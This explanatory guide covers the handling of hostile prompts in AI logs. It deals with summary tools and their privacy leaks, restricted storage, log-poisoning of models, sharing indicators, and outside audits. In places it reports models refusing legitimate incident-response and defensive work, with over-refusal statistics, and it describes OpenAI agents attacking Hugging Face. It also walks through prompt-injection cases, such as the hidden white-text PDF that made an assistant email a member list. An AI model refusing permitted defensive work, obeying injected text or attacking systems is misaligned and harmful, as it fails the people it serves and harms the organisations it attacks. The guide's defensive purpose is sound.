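Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". In 2026 it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each. In its guidance for them, Anthropic was unusually frank about how such summaries fail.

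If a model has to identify what the assistant did wrong in every conversation, and there is no option for "nothing", it will produce a fault even for conversations in which the assistant behaved well. An operator's summary form has the same weakness if it has a required field for "harm".

The descriptions also tend to overstate harm. Anthropic instructs the model to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. The model might describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A group's label often reflects its most worrying conversations, so harmless ones get the same label. The descriptions are useful for noticing problems but misleading as a measure of how common a harm is, and Anthropic advises against using them that way.

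The original validation covered only descriptions of topics, and about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Nobody had checked the accuracy of descriptions of the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, which are closer to what a security log needs.

Summaries can leak private details too. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted examples, they leaked at least one string from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Publishing only groups of 25 or more and masking suspicious patterns reduced this to zero, but left 22 of the 54 summaries unpublished. Some of the masking patterns were written to match the planted strings, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would catch other private details. Mehta acknowledges that such filters miss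 people identified by description instead of by name.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that planted conversations could make a local copy of Clio reveal the medical history in up to 65% of targeted artificial chats, and that automated privacy checks missed major leaks. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know a study's topic or when conversations were being sampled for it. Annamalai and colleagues reply that more people will know these details as more outside researchers get access. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from Anthropic's published results and failed, but their audit assumed an attacker who only reads what the company publishes, so it doesn't address Annamalai and colleagues' objection.

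Google researchers have proposed a design with a mathematical guarantee. In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the result. For two sets of conversations $x$ and $x'$ that differ by a single conversation, and any possible set of results $E$, the system $M$ must satisfy:

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

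The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less anyone can learn about that conversation. Urania groups the conversations with a method that adds random noise. A model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most frequent keywords, so it can't quote the prompts.

The guarantee covers one conversation at a time. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that a user with many conversations can therefore influence several parts of the result. The method is suited to statistics and can't be used to describe a single incident, because describing the library's PDF would break the guarantee.

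### Testing a description on a second analyst

An operator can test its summaries by checking whether an analyst who reads only the summary assigns the same category and priority as one who reads the payload. The library could have one analyst label 50 closed records, including most of the serious ones, from the payloads and another label the same records from the summaries.

People disagree even when they read the same text, so the test needs a third analyst who also works from the payloads. Suppose the two payload readers agree on 45 records, and the summary reader agrees with the first of them on 35. The ten-record difference suggests that the summaries leave something out. With only 50 records, the true agreement rate for the summaries could be from about 56% to 81%, so the test can expose a bad template but is too small to show which of two good ones is better. Reading the disagreements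 can help explain them. If the summary reader keeps giving low priority to attacks that worked, the writers are probably forgetting to include the outcome.

This checks only whether a description contains enough detail. To find out whether it contains too much, the library could give two security testers isolated copies of the assistant, then give one the description and the other only the technique's name. If the tester with the description gets the attack working much sooner, the description is too detailed. Nobody should run this experiment on a request about weapons, so the library would have to rely on a specialist's opinion in those cases.

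### Mistakes that nobody can recheck

A sanitised record kept without its payload has the same weakness as the hash-only log in Kamimura's draft, because nobody can recheck its judgement. A description can also make a mistaken judgement look justified. If a reviewer summarises the novelist's harmless scene as "request for poisoning instructions, refused, severity high", later readers will agree with the severity rating.

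In Anthropic's pilot, nobody could read the conversations behind the results, which made errors hard to catch. The outside researchers therefore first tested their questions on a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withdrew one question's results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had distorted them. Similarly, when Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts, they couldn't count a technique that an account's summary had left out.

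The organization logging the input should keep a restricted copy wherever the law allows, put its reference in the description, and retain it at least until the user has had a fair chance to appeal. Someone also has to read the copy from time to time. Sumers and colleagues describe how Anthropic's staff followed up a worrying report by reading both the exchanges that the model had cited and a random sample. The random sample matters because, if the model's interpretation of a user is wrong, it may cite only the exchanges that support that interpretation.

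Some payloads can't be kept, and others will reach the end of their retention period. Before a payload is deleted, a second person should check the description against it, if the law allows them to view it, and the record should show who did this and when. After deletion, anyone who doubts the description can only ask the two people who saw the original.

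## Storing and reading hostile text

A library that keeps the original text along with its description is storing a working attack. It has to control who opens the text and protect the people and programs that do.

### Building a restricted copy

The library's record refers to its restricted copies as RC-1 to RC-4. If those references led to a folder beside the ordinary log, anyone who broke into one would have both. The copies belong in separate storage with its own sign-ins and encryption keys.

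A common arrangement uses two layers of keys. The software creates a new key for each copy, encrypts the copy with it, and then has a separate key service encrypt that key with a master key. To open RC-2, a reviewer asks the key service to decrypt RC-2's key. The storage administrator can't read the stored copies, and the key service can log every request. Deletion is also easier, because once the library destroys RC-2's key, any encrypted copies left on old backups become unreadable.

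Each access request should give a reason specific enough for somebody to dispute, such as "checking the category of request 48213 against page three" rather than "investigation". A second person approves the request, and access expires after about an hour. The access log records who opened which copy, when, why and with whose approval. Reviewers shouldn't be able to edit the log, and somebody has to read it occasionally, because it won't deter anyone who knows that it goes unread.

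Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes a similar system for reviewing possible abuse. Reviewers can see only content that the monitoring system has flagged. They work from secured workstations, need temporary approval, and look up items by request number. Because they need a request number, they can't search the store for the name of someone they know.

Every copy also needs an expiry date, which the software should set when it creates the copy, based on the operator's retention periods. The software should then delete the copy on that date unless somebody extends the date and gives a reason, such as a court order or a user's appeal.

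### What malware analysts do

Security researchers have stored dangerous files for decades. By convention they put a malware sample in an encrypted archive, name it by its hash, and open it only on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. The encryption prevents people from running the sample by accident and stops antivirus software from deleting it. It doesn't restrict access, because the usual password, "infected", is known throughout the field.

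The library can adopt two practices used for malware samples, opening files on an isolated machine and naming them by hash. It should also check that no filter "cleans" files on their way into restricted storage, because a cleaned PDF might no longer contain the hidden line of white text. A well-known password is not enough protection for jailbreaks, because misusing one takes only copy and paste, while misusing a malware sample takes some skill.

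Analysts "defang" web addresses, for example by writing "hxxp" for "http", so that nobody clicks on one by mistake. This is good practice in reports, but in a restricted copy it would change the text, and the hash would no longer match.

A malicious program normally does nothing until a computer runs it, so an analyst can study its code as text. But a prompt injection takes effect when a model reads it, and a graphic description of abuse affects a person when they read it, so neither reader can examine the text without being exposed to its effects.

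### Text that interferes with the viewer

Ordinary software can also mishandle stored text. Most log viewers are web pages, and browsers treat certain characters as markup, the code that controls how a page looks and behaves. If the viewer inserts a stored prompt into its page unchanged, the browser may run a script from the prompt with the signed-in employee's access. Even an embedded image can reveal that somebody has opened the log if the browser loads it from an attacker's server.

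The standard defence is escaping, in which the viewer replaces special characters with codes that the browser displays as text instead of interpreting as HTML. For example, `<b>urgent</b>` becomes `&lt;b&gt;urgent&lt;/b&gt;` in the page's code, so the reviewer sees the original characters instead of a bold word.

| In the stored text | What can go wrong | What the viewer should do |
|---|---|---|
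| Markup | The browser runs a script or fetches an outside image | Escape it and show it as plain text |
| A line break | One message looks like two log entries, the second of them forged | Store entries in a structured format and show the break as `\n` |
| Terminal control codes | Text on an engineer's screen changes colour, moves or disappears | Show each code as visible characters |
| Invisible or direction-changing characters | The reviewer reads something different from what the model received | Show each one by its number, such as `[U+200B]` |
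| An equals sign at the start of a spreadsheet cell | The spreadsheet treats the message as a formula | Import the column as text |

Software should store hostile text exactly as it arrived and escape it only when displaying it. Web pages, terminals and spreadsheets each need different escaping, so no single escaped version is safe in all of them. Altering the stored copy would also damage the evidence.

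In the library's case, extracting the text of page three discards its colour, which makes the hidden instruction readable but also removes the evidence that it was white. To confirm the colour, the reviewer has to open the PDF itself on an isolated machine with no network connection.

### When a model reads the log

Text in a log can also contain instructions to an AI model that reads it. Many security teams now use models to sort alerts and summarise incidents, so this risk extends well beyond the library.

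*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on three jobs: classifying logs, summarising them and recommending repairs. Summarising was substantially more vulnerable than the other two, perhaps because a free-text answer can go wrong in more ways. The experiments compared an undefended set-up with three defences: structuring the prompt, cleaning the log's fields, and limiting the form of the model's answer. Newer models may well resist better. Still, an operator with thousands of flags most wants summaries from a model, so summaries deserve the most checking.

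Telling the model to treat log text as data is worth doing, but it works only if the model complies. Removing the model's tools limits what it can do even if hostile text misleads it. For example, a model that can only write a report can't email the member list. It also shouldn't be able to close a case or delete an entry.

Its report can still be wrong, so a reviewer should compare its conclusions with records that the attacker couldn't write to. If a summary of the library's incident left out the email, the reviewer could find the omission by checking the mail server's log. A short program could do part of this work by checking that every tool call in the trace appears in the summary.

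### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face had to do this kind of reading quickly. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had connected several signals and detected an intruder. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), investigators gave a log of more than 17,000 events to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

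The team first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log inside the company.

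*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face published later. It covers the actions investigators could recover, about 17,600 over four and a half days, in some 6,280 groups. Much of the detail came from the attacking agent's own logs, which the investigators had recovered from an outside machine. They compared these logs with the platform's records, a valuable check because an intruder's log may be incomplete or misleading.

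The work also narrowed the estimate of the damage. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data. By the end of the month it could say that the only customer content the intruder had accessed was five datasets, along with some operational records of search queries.

On 16 July, the investigators couldn't tell from the logs whose model had carried out the attack, or whether it was a hosted model or one the attacker ran privately, because commands look the same whichever model writes them. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. According to its later technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack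 without Hugging Face's analysis.

### Why the providers block, and whom they now let through

Providers have a serious reason for these blocks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone planning to fix them or to exploit them. A provider that unblocked everyone who claimed to be investigating an incident would also unblock people like the criminal in the OALABS logs, who called his attacks authorised. Hugging Face itself says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

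However, models sometimes refuse to help defenders. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending computer systems in a supervised competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis.

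A log's content probably does more to trigger a block than the task of reading it, which would help explain why that zero seems to contradict Hugging Face's experience. The students' log questions shared little vocabulary with attacks, while Hugging Face was submitting attack commands in bulk. The models and their safeguards had also changed since 2024.

Adding "I am authorised" to a prompt is a poor way to get past a refusal. Prompts that said the work was authorised were refused more often than those that didn't, 21.8% against 11.6%. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something risky, which would explain part of the gap. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer a prompt it previously refused.

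Cisco Talos, part of a company that sells security products, wants each organisation to choose its own guardrails, so that an attacker can't disrupt an investigation by filling the evidence with text that a model will refuse to read. This would suit Hugging Face. But criminals can also register organisations, so somebody would have to distinguish those from legitimate ones.

Providers have responded by verifying customers in advance. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme in which vetted defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or write detection rules. The scheme still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the scheme after the incident.

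Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The lowest, open to individuals as well as organisations, covers incident response and malware analysis. The company aims to decide applications for that tier in two days and warns that some permitted work may still be blocked. Members normally have to accept data retention, so sending an incident log for analysis leaves another copy with the provider. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can steer it. The company is therefore also building its strongest model into security products that return only a specific result, such as a patch.

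Two days is quick for vetting, but the attack on Hugging Face would have been nearly half over by then. An operator should apply before it needs the access. Hugging Face advises operators to have a capable model tested and ready on machines they control. A town library can't afford that, and should instead ask in advance whether the firm it would call in an emergency has such a model.

### The people who read it

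Hostile text can also hurt the people who review it. In late 2021 and early 2022, workers in Kenya read and labelled passages about sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI train a filter. All four workers *TIME* interviewed in 2023 said the job had left them mentally scarred. Four interviews are too few to tell how common such harm is, but they are some evidence that text without pictures can cause it.

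Spence and colleagues surveyed content moderators in 2024 and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter. Moderators who were exposed to distressing material more frequently had more distress and more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. The link was weaker among those who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered. A survey taken at one time can't prove that the work caused the distress, though the pattern is consistent with that.

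Most experiments on reducing exposure use images. In 2019, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan of Google showed working reviewers pictures in greyscale, which significantly improved how the job affected them emotionally. Blurring the whole picture made the work difficult. Das, Dang and Lease found in 2020 that letting people unblur only the parts they needed to see reduced the emotional impact without making decisions slower or less accurate.

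Removing colour doesn't apply to text, but a log viewer could imitate the second design by showing the category and a safe-language description first and hiding the original until the reviewer chooses to reveal it. Nobody seems to have tested this as carefully as the image tools.

The surest way to protect reviewers is to have them read less of this material. A second automated check would filter out most of the libraries' false alarms before anyone read them. Several people should share the remaining reading, with a daily limit on the worst categories and the right to skip an item without giving a reason. They should also know in advance what kind of material to expect. Spence and colleagues' evidence suggests that giving it all to one person working alone would be a bad arrangement.

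### Material that an operator may not keep

Some payloads are illegal to hold even in restricted storage. The clearest example is child sexual abuse imagery. Knowingly possessing it is a crime under US federal law, and wanting to study an attack is not a general defence.

A US service provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible, though federal law doesn't require it to search for such material. The provider must then preserve the report's contents for a year, a period Congress extended from 90 days in 2024. It must store them securely and limit employees' access to what the law requires. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 for a first offence, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users.

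The preserved file is under legal hold for investigators and shouldn't go into the store where analysts replay attacks. Nobody should send it to a colleague for a second opinion or to a model for a summary. The ordinary record can contain the time, the account, the file's hash, the report number and a description that gives only the category.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids making an indecent photograph of a child, and the courts count knowingly copying or downloading a file as making one. The Act also covers computer-generated images that look like photographs. Possession is a separate offence. There are defences for people with a legitimate reason and for copying that is necessary to investigate crime, but an operator would have to establish them afterwards. It is safer to stop, leave the file where it is and ask the police what to do.

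The Online Safety Act 2023 provides for a duty on regulated user-to-user and search services to report to the National Crime Agency any abuse content they detect and haven't already reported. The Act leaves the deadlines and the data that a service must preserve to regulations, so operators need to check the current regulations. An assistant that only answers one library member at a time may fall outside both kinds of service, but the criminal law on possession still applies to the library.

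Written prompts are usually easier to keep than images, because the US federal ban on possessing child sexual abuse material concerns images. But a text log can contain material restricted by UK law. In England and Wales it is an offence to possess written advice on sexually abusing children, and UK terrorism law covers some documents likely to be useful to a terrorist unless the holder has a reasonable excuse.

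Automatic logging makes this harder because software can copy an upload before anyone has seen it. These imagery offences generally depend on knowledge, so that copying doesn't normally make the operator a criminal. Once a reviewer recognises the file, though, the operator knows about it, and there may be further copies in the log, the backups and a monitoring company's systems. An operator that accepts images should compare uploads with lists of known abuse images before copying them anywhere. These lists can't catch newly generated images, and Amazon's experience shows that a loose setting can produce many false matches. The operator also needs to know in advance every place its software sends a copy.

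## Sharing findings outside the organisation

The libraries that share the assistant have the same weakness, so a PDF that worked against it at one library would probably work at the others. The library that found the PDF should warn the others, but it has to decide whether to send the file, a description of it or something in between.

Security teams usually share indicators, which are signs of an attack, such as a file's hash or a server's address, that others can search for in their own systems. According to Anvilogic's *Prompt Compromise Defense*, security researcher Thomas Roccia uses the term "indicators of prompt compromise" for patterns in prompts that suggest somebody is exploiting or misusing a model. Hostile prompts are awkward to share as indicators because the most precise description of one is its full text.

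### What can serve as an indicator

The PDF's hash contains no readable content and produces almost no false matches, but the attacker can avoid a match by changing one date in the festival programme.

Sharing a prompt's exact wording reveals the whole attack, and attackers can easily evade a rule that matches only that wording. Filigran's *PromptIntel* describes software that imports hostile prompts from a shared collection, each with its raw text and a rule that matches only that text. A company that installs the software therefore also receives a collection of attacks. dogesec, which imports the same collection, calls this kind of matching brittle and uses rules written for NOVA, Roccia's pattern-matching tool for prompts. A NOVA rule can combine key phrases with a test of meaning.

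The library could write a rule that reveals none of the attacker's wording, such as one that flags white-on-white text containing an email address. A rule that flagged any invisible text would catch many scanned documents, because scanning software often adds an invisible text layer to make pages searchable. Rules based on familiar attack phrases also flag security articles that quote them, as Google found when it searched the web for injections.

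Anyone writing a detection pattern needs to know what the attack looked like. In an article in the AI Incident Database, Roccia discusses an Anthropic report that omitted the exact prompts, and says the only option was to infer what the attackers might have typed. A detection pattern based on such inferences may match the guessed prompts but miss the ones the attackers used.

### Matching by meaning

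A similarity measure can find reworded versions of a prompt. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, designed one for companies like Microsoft, their employer, whose separate AI services can't freely show one another their users' prompts. The software replaces names and account numbers with placeholders, and a model turns the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct text from an embedding, so BinaryShield keeps only the sign of each number. This leaves a fingerprint of 768 ones and zeros in the main tests. It then flips some of these bits at random, keeping each one with probability

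$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+1}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. At $\alpha = 2$, the software flips about 92 of the 768 bits. Two prompts match if their fingerprints differ in few enough places.

After GPT-4o paraphrased the attacks, BinaryShield matched 95% of them to the originals, and 92% of its matches were correct. SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, matched 80%, and 75% of its matches were correct. Both methods were nearly perfect when GPT-4o replaced ten words or fewer.

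However, half of the test pairs were attacks, which is far more than in real traffic. The two percentages for BinaryShield imply that it also matched about 8% of the unrelated pairs:

$$0.95 \times \frac{1 - 0.92}{0.92} \approx 0.083$$

At that rate, a single shared fingerprint would match about 80,000 of the libraries' million yearly requests. A stricter threshold would produce fewer matches but miss more paraphrases. Sorting the requests by similarity and reading the closest few would be more practical. In a larger test that ranked entries this way, Gill and colleagues report 79.2% accuracy in finding the right variant, which is 93% of the accuracy achieved with unprotected embeddings.

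The privacy protection is also weaker than it may look, because the noise setting applies separately to each of the 768 bits in a prompt's fingerprint. Someone with the same embedding model could guess a prompt and compare its fingerprint with the shared one. A correct guess would differ in about 92 bits, while two random fingerprints differ in about 384. Any fingerprint that helps defenders find a prompt also helps other people test guesses about it, so fingerprints are better shared within a closed group than on a public list.

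### Techniques and addresses

A named technique stays useful for longer because it still applies when the next attacker changes the wording. From "hidden text in an uploaded file", the other libraries can learn what to repair. However, the phrase is too broad to use as a search term, and attackers can learn from it which method worked.

The library should probably send the outside email address first. Recipients can search their mail logs for it in minutes and should get few false matches. However, the attacker can open a new account just as quickly, and may have stolen the old one from somebody else.

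Other technical indicators may expire sooner than they used to. File hashes, for example, change whenever malware is rebuilt, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents kept testing and rebuilding its malware until security products no longer recognised it.

| Indicator | How an attacker escapes it | False matches | Harmful content revealed |
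|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Change one character | Almost none | None, unless the input is easy to guess |
| Exact text | Change one word | Few, mostly quotations | All of it |
| Text pattern | Reword it or hide it differently | Depends on how broad the rule is | Sometimes key phrases |
| Similarity fingerprint | Change the approach, or paraphrase until one version gets through | Many in ordinary traffic | No readable text, but others can test guesses |
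| Named technique | Switch to another technique | Too many to search for alone | The method, but not the wording |
| Network data | Open a new account or rent a new server | Few for a private server, many for a shared one | None, but it may identify an innocent owner |

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was the first public account of GTG-1002, the operation that used Claude Code to attack companies and governments. It reported roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed successful intrusions, and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The report contained no file hashes, domains or network addresses, and identified the attackers' hacking tools only by type, such as password crackers.

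Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said Anthropic's report contained no actionable intelligence and that security products could already detect the techniques it described. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* also quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. She credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wanted prompts, code samples and details of where the model had failed. In The Stack, a specialist known as djnn said threat reports usually contain domains, hashes, phishing addresses, the attackers' tools, ATT&CK labels and recommendations.

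Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements, but didn't want to give them to the general public. According to the report, Anthropic also notified authorities and, where appropriate, affected organisations.

Klein answers only part of the complaint. A company that received the indicators could check whether the group had been in its own network, and if several companies found the same servers, they would have good evidence that the operation was real. But they couldn't check the 80 to 90% figure, and Beaumont couldn't have checked it from a public list of domains, because Anthropic had estimated it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to its own model.

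The attribution to China relies on two kinds of evidence. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, which outsiders could have checked if they had had the addresses. He also said that the operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday. Outsiders would need Anthropic's usage logs to check those work patterns.

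Those without a sharing agreement were left out, presumably including most small companies and independent researchers. If Anthropic overlooked one of the group's victims, that victim's staff had nothing specific to search for. The loss is smaller given Beaumont's point about existing detections, since an organisation with good monitoring might have noticed the tools anyway. But its staff wouldn't have learned from an alert about a common password cracker that they were dealing with a state espionage group.

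Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, because attackers abandon a server when they see it on a public list. But by November it had banned the accounts it found, so the group knew that somebody had noticed. Anthropic could have published older indicators a few months later, when the group had probably moved on, so that everyone could search their past logs for them. That would have answered much of Beaumont's complaint with little downside.

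The lack of checkable evidence also left more room for arguments about motive. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor that had released open models, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get such models regulated out of existence. A list of domains wouldn't have settled the argument about motive, but it might have moved the discussion back to what happened. Anthropic's account of that included some unflattering details, such as Claude's tendency to invent credentials that didn't work.

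The security company Volexity had published indicators that October in a report on another group suspected of using AI. Volexity had to infer the use of a language model from clues such as nonsensical decisions, while Anthropic had the model's records, and neither company's evidence could replace the other's.

### What Anthropic printed in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. In illicit distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers without permission.

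This time the company published indicators for many of its cases. It listed domains, a network address and package names for a network of dating apps that used Claude to play invented people. For a network of about 70 fake news sites, it printed a sample and offered the full list separately. It wrote the web addresses in the defanged form that malware analysts use.

The report also includes prompts that other labs used to extract Claude's reasoning, which it calls a small sample of their techniques. Elsewhere it mostly quotes short phrases or describes the method, such as splitting a weapons project across many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. It explains step by step how one group automated its search for flaws in network equipment, but describes the exploits without including working code.

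Anthropic sent some details only to the companies that could use them. It gave Apple and Google indicators specific to their app stores, such as the publisher identities behind the dating apps, and told other AI labs about the misuse of their models. These choices are easy to defend, because only Apple and Google can remove a publisher from their stores. But the public report describes how the apps evaded app-store review, for example by hiding some features during it, so other fraudsters can read about the method.

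In the biology cases, Anthropic says it withheld the institutions, countries, specific agents and research techniques. It still names several viruses, so the withheld information must be more detailed than those names. Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists, that it doesn't claim they intended harm, and that identifying them could endanger them. This is a good reason to leave out names, but the omissions also prevent outsiders from checking the cases where a mistaken accusation would be especially damaging.

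### Gambit's report on Mexico

Outside investigators don't always have to rely on a provider for evidence of an attack. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and investigators recovered a forensic record of the attack. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) contrasts this case with GTG-1002, which only Anthropic's monitoring had detected.

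Gambit Security, which investigated the Mexican government breaches, published a blog post on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Gambit delayed and edited the technical report after requests to reduce risk. A 45-day gap gives victims time to replace passwords and close holes before other attackers can study the method. Other governments with similar systems had only the blog post's outline during that time, so a publisher that delays a report should send them the technical details privately.

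Accounts of the breach differ even though a record was recovered. Live Science attributes it to a small group and Check Point Research to a single operator. The stolen data reportedly included 195 million identities, but Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure can't be a count of living residents. Removing details from a report makes such questions harder to settle, so its publisher should say what kinds it removed.

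### Who may pass it on

Most security teams mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The labels tell recipients how far they may pass something on:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing within the recipient's organisation, with those who need to know.
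- TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The labels depend on trust. They don't encrypt anything or override freedom-of-information laws, which may apply to a public library. An analyst who pastes an AMBER report into a hosted chatbot also gives it to the chatbot's provider, so the sender should say whether that is acceptable.

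Industry sharing agreements set rules in advance, including who may join, what members may do with the information and whether they may name its source. FS-ISAC runs this kind of exchange for the financial industry. In 2025, several large AI developers agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats and weaknesses.

Sharing can also bring information in. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about suspicious activity, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner. A model provider can see someone writing propaganda and a social network can see how far it spreads, but neither sees both. However, sharing agreements favour organisations large enough to have information to offer in return. A town library is more likely to get warnings from its software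 supplier or a national cybersecurity agency.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell the data protection authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the library were in the EU and became aware when its reviewer confirmed the attack on 16 October, it would have until 19 October, though it could send details in stages. The authority needs to know what kind of data leaked, roughly how many people it concerns, the likely consequences and what the library has done about them, but it doesn't normally need the attacker's wording. If the risk to members were high, the library would have to tell them too.

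An authority can also warn people the victim would never reach. In the week of Anthropic's September report, three US agencies publicly accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

Both people and AI systems will read anything published openly. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, begins an article on prompt injection by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, read text from its images or open the links listed among its indicators. An agent that follows hidden instructions may still ignore this warning. Publishers can reduce the risk by leaving out any wording that human readers don't need.

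### Letting outsiders read the records

On-site inspection lets outsiders check claims that indicators can't settle. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two people from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, read its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

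The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was for one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back to clarify how it had assembled the data and to provide a fuller set after they noted gaps. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the scope.

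The investigators had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms of their access. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They state at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

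That statement is valuable because it comes from people who had access to the unredacted material, but readers still have to trust their judgement of what was important. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the work. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

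A similar visit could have tested Anthropic's estimate of how much of GTG-1002's work the AI did. But it wouldn't have helped a company search its network for the attackers, so inspection works best alongside indicators of compromise.

### What the library should send

The table below assumes the library has confirmed the attack and switched off the email tool. The library should send the first warning the same day, even if the description is incomplete.

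| Recipient | What to send | Form | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries with the same assistant | The outside address, the PDF's hash, the technique and the temporary repair | Short warning, TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The instruction's wording and the member's identity |
| Assistant's supplier and model provider | The full instruction, the model version and the tool calls | Encrypted file to a named security contact, TLP:RED | The member list and the member's identity |
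| Industry sharing group | The technique, a pattern for white text and, if still useful, the address | Structured indicators, TLP:GREEN | The instruction's wording |
| Data protection authority | The kind of data, the number of people, the likely consequences and the response | The authority's own form, within its deadline | The payload, unless the authority asks for it |
| Police | The timeline, the address, the relevant account records and the original PDF | A copy with its hash, handed over as the police direct | Unrelated members' conversations |
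| Affected members | What data left, when, and what fraud to watch for | A plain letter | The instruction and the uploader's name |
| Outside inspectors | The complete record and the restricted copies | Supervised access, with redaction terms agreed beforehand | Unrelated conversations |
| The public | What happened, how many people it affected and what the library repaired | A web page after the repair, TLP:CLEAR | The payload, the outside address and anything that identifies the uploader |
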